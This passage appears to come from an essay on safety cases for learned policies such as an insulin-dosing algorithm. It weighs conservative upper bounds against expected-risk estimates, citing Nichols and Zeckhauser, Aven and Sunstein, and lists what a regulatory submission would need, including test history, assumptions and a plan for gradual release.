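All five premises presuppose that a conservative demonstration is worth asking for. Nichols and Zeckhauser dispute this. Pessimistic inputs multiply, so doubling each of five factors makes a risk estimate 32 times too high, but they consider the exaggeration less serious than its unevenness across risks. Suppose chemical A is twice as dangerous as chemical B, but analysts overestimate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten. B will look more dangerous, and a regulator who bans it will increase the harm if people switch to A.

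Upper confidence bounds can have the same effect. Suppose the existing insulin policy has caused 80 harms in 10,000 episodes, while a new one has caused two in 500. The estimated risks are 0.8% and 0.4%, but the upper bounds are about 0.96% and 1.25%. Under a 1% ceiling, the existing policy passes and the new one fails, although the new one is probably safer. The evidence that it is safer is still thin, because a policy with a 0.8% risk would cause two or fewer harms in 500 episodes about 24% of the time. More testing would therefore be sensible.

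Nichols and Zeckhauser would base the decision on the expected risk. In their example, chemical A is known with certainty to carry a cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. Chemical B has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 1,000. B's expected risk is therefore 1 in 20,000, half that of A, though many people would avoid B because of its worst case.

The expected risk can be the stricter standard. If B's worst case were 1 in 100, its expected risk would be 1 in 2,000, five times A's. A 95% upper bound on B's risk would still be zero, because it excludes the remaining 5% of the probability. A regulator who relied on that bound would choose the more dangerous chemical. A confidence level is therefore a crude safeguard, and it can be too weak when the unlikely cases are very bad.

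In *On the use of conservatism in risk assessments*, Aven (2016) also concludes that analysts should avoid conservatism and use their best judgements, so that decision makers can compare options properly. He recommends adding sensitivity analyses and assessing how strong the underlying knowledge is. For a learned policy, this would mean reporting a risk of 0.4%, showing how it changes with the mix of patients, and stating how well anyone understands the differences between the test and real use.

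*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) argues that a strong version of a rule putting the burden of proof on whoever creates a possible risk gives no guidance, because doing nothing also creates risks. A Seldonian algorithm avoids this problem only by treating "no solution found" as acceptable, even when the existing policy is harming people.

In *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) argue that the FDA has a related bias and worries far more about approving a bad drug than about failing to approve a good one, partly to avoid blame. The permitted error rate has the same bias because it limits wrongful releases but not wrongful refusals.

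Others defend caution. In Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?*, the director of health standards at the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration disputes the view in Congress that risk experts are overcautious. Aven himself gives a practical reason for conservatism. If a system meets the criteria even with pessimistic values, that strongly supports the belief that its real risk meets them too. The Safety Case Forum considers conservatism most important near a "cliff edge".

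Learned policies provide two more reasons. First, a developer chooses what to submit and can try again after a failure, so the estimates that reach a regulator tend to be too low. Second, a best estimate normally gives no weight to a hazard that nobody has thought of. In Nichols and Zeckhauser's own example of lead in petrol, the EPA's estimate of deaths from heart disease was probably too low because it left out several groups. It left out women because the study linking lead to blood pressure found a statistically significant result only for men. It also left out non-white men and men under 40 or over 59, because the best data on heart disease came from white men aged 40 to 59.

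These arguments favor applying caution when making the decision rather than hiding it in the estimate. The Safety Case Forum describes a plant that installed a safety lock to keep workers away from highly radioactive fuel. When staff tested it with real fuel, the door still opened because the radiation was too weak to trigger the lock. The plant's figures were so pessimistic that staff hadn't realized how small the danger was. If a developer reports the estimate, the bound and the reasons for the difference, the regulator can be as cautious as the situation warrants.

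### What a submission would have to add

These objections leave a narrower claim than the one with five premises. It assumes that the regulator derives a ceiling for the particular policy and sets a maximum δ in advance, and that the developer tests a single candidate on fresh episodes that represent real use. Under those conditions, a pass is a conservative demonstration with respect to sampling error, because the procedure would rarely release a policy over the ceiling. That could be most of the safety case for a mild, common and reversible harm, but it can only be a small part of the case for a lethal one.

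To turn a pass into a full case, a developer would have to add:

- **The origin of the ceiling.** This includes the yearly limit, the policy's share of it, the number of episodes per person and the risk to the most exposed group.
- **The estimate as well as the bound.** In the running example these are 0.4% and 0.91%. The regulator also needs the chance that a good policy would have passed, which shows how much the test favors refusal.
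- **The history of the test.** The developer should report every earlier attempt, every refusal and any reuse of data.
- **The assumptions and their weak points.** The Safety Case Forum cites an ONR principle that a safety case should identify its areas of optimism and uncertainty along with its strengths. For each assumption, the developer could state how wrong it would have to be for the policy to fail.
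- **An explanation of each harm.** Four harms are few enough to investigate individually.
- **Protection that doesn't depend on the test.** A fixed maximum dose is one example. The developer also needs to show that it wouldn't fail for the same reason as the policy.
- **A comparison with the alternatives.** These include the existing policy and any further safety measures that the developer rejected as too costly.
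- **A plan for gradual release.** Bishop and colleagues recommend introducing new systems in small numbers and monitoring them, since real use can reveal that the original claim was wrong.

The plan for gradual release can be as specific as the test. The manufacturer might give the insulin policy to 100 patients for 30 days, which is 3,000 episodes, and withdraw it if more than 40 episodes are harmful. If the episodes are independent, the chance of withdrawal is about 3% for a policy with a true risk of 1% and more than 99% for one with a true risk of 2%.
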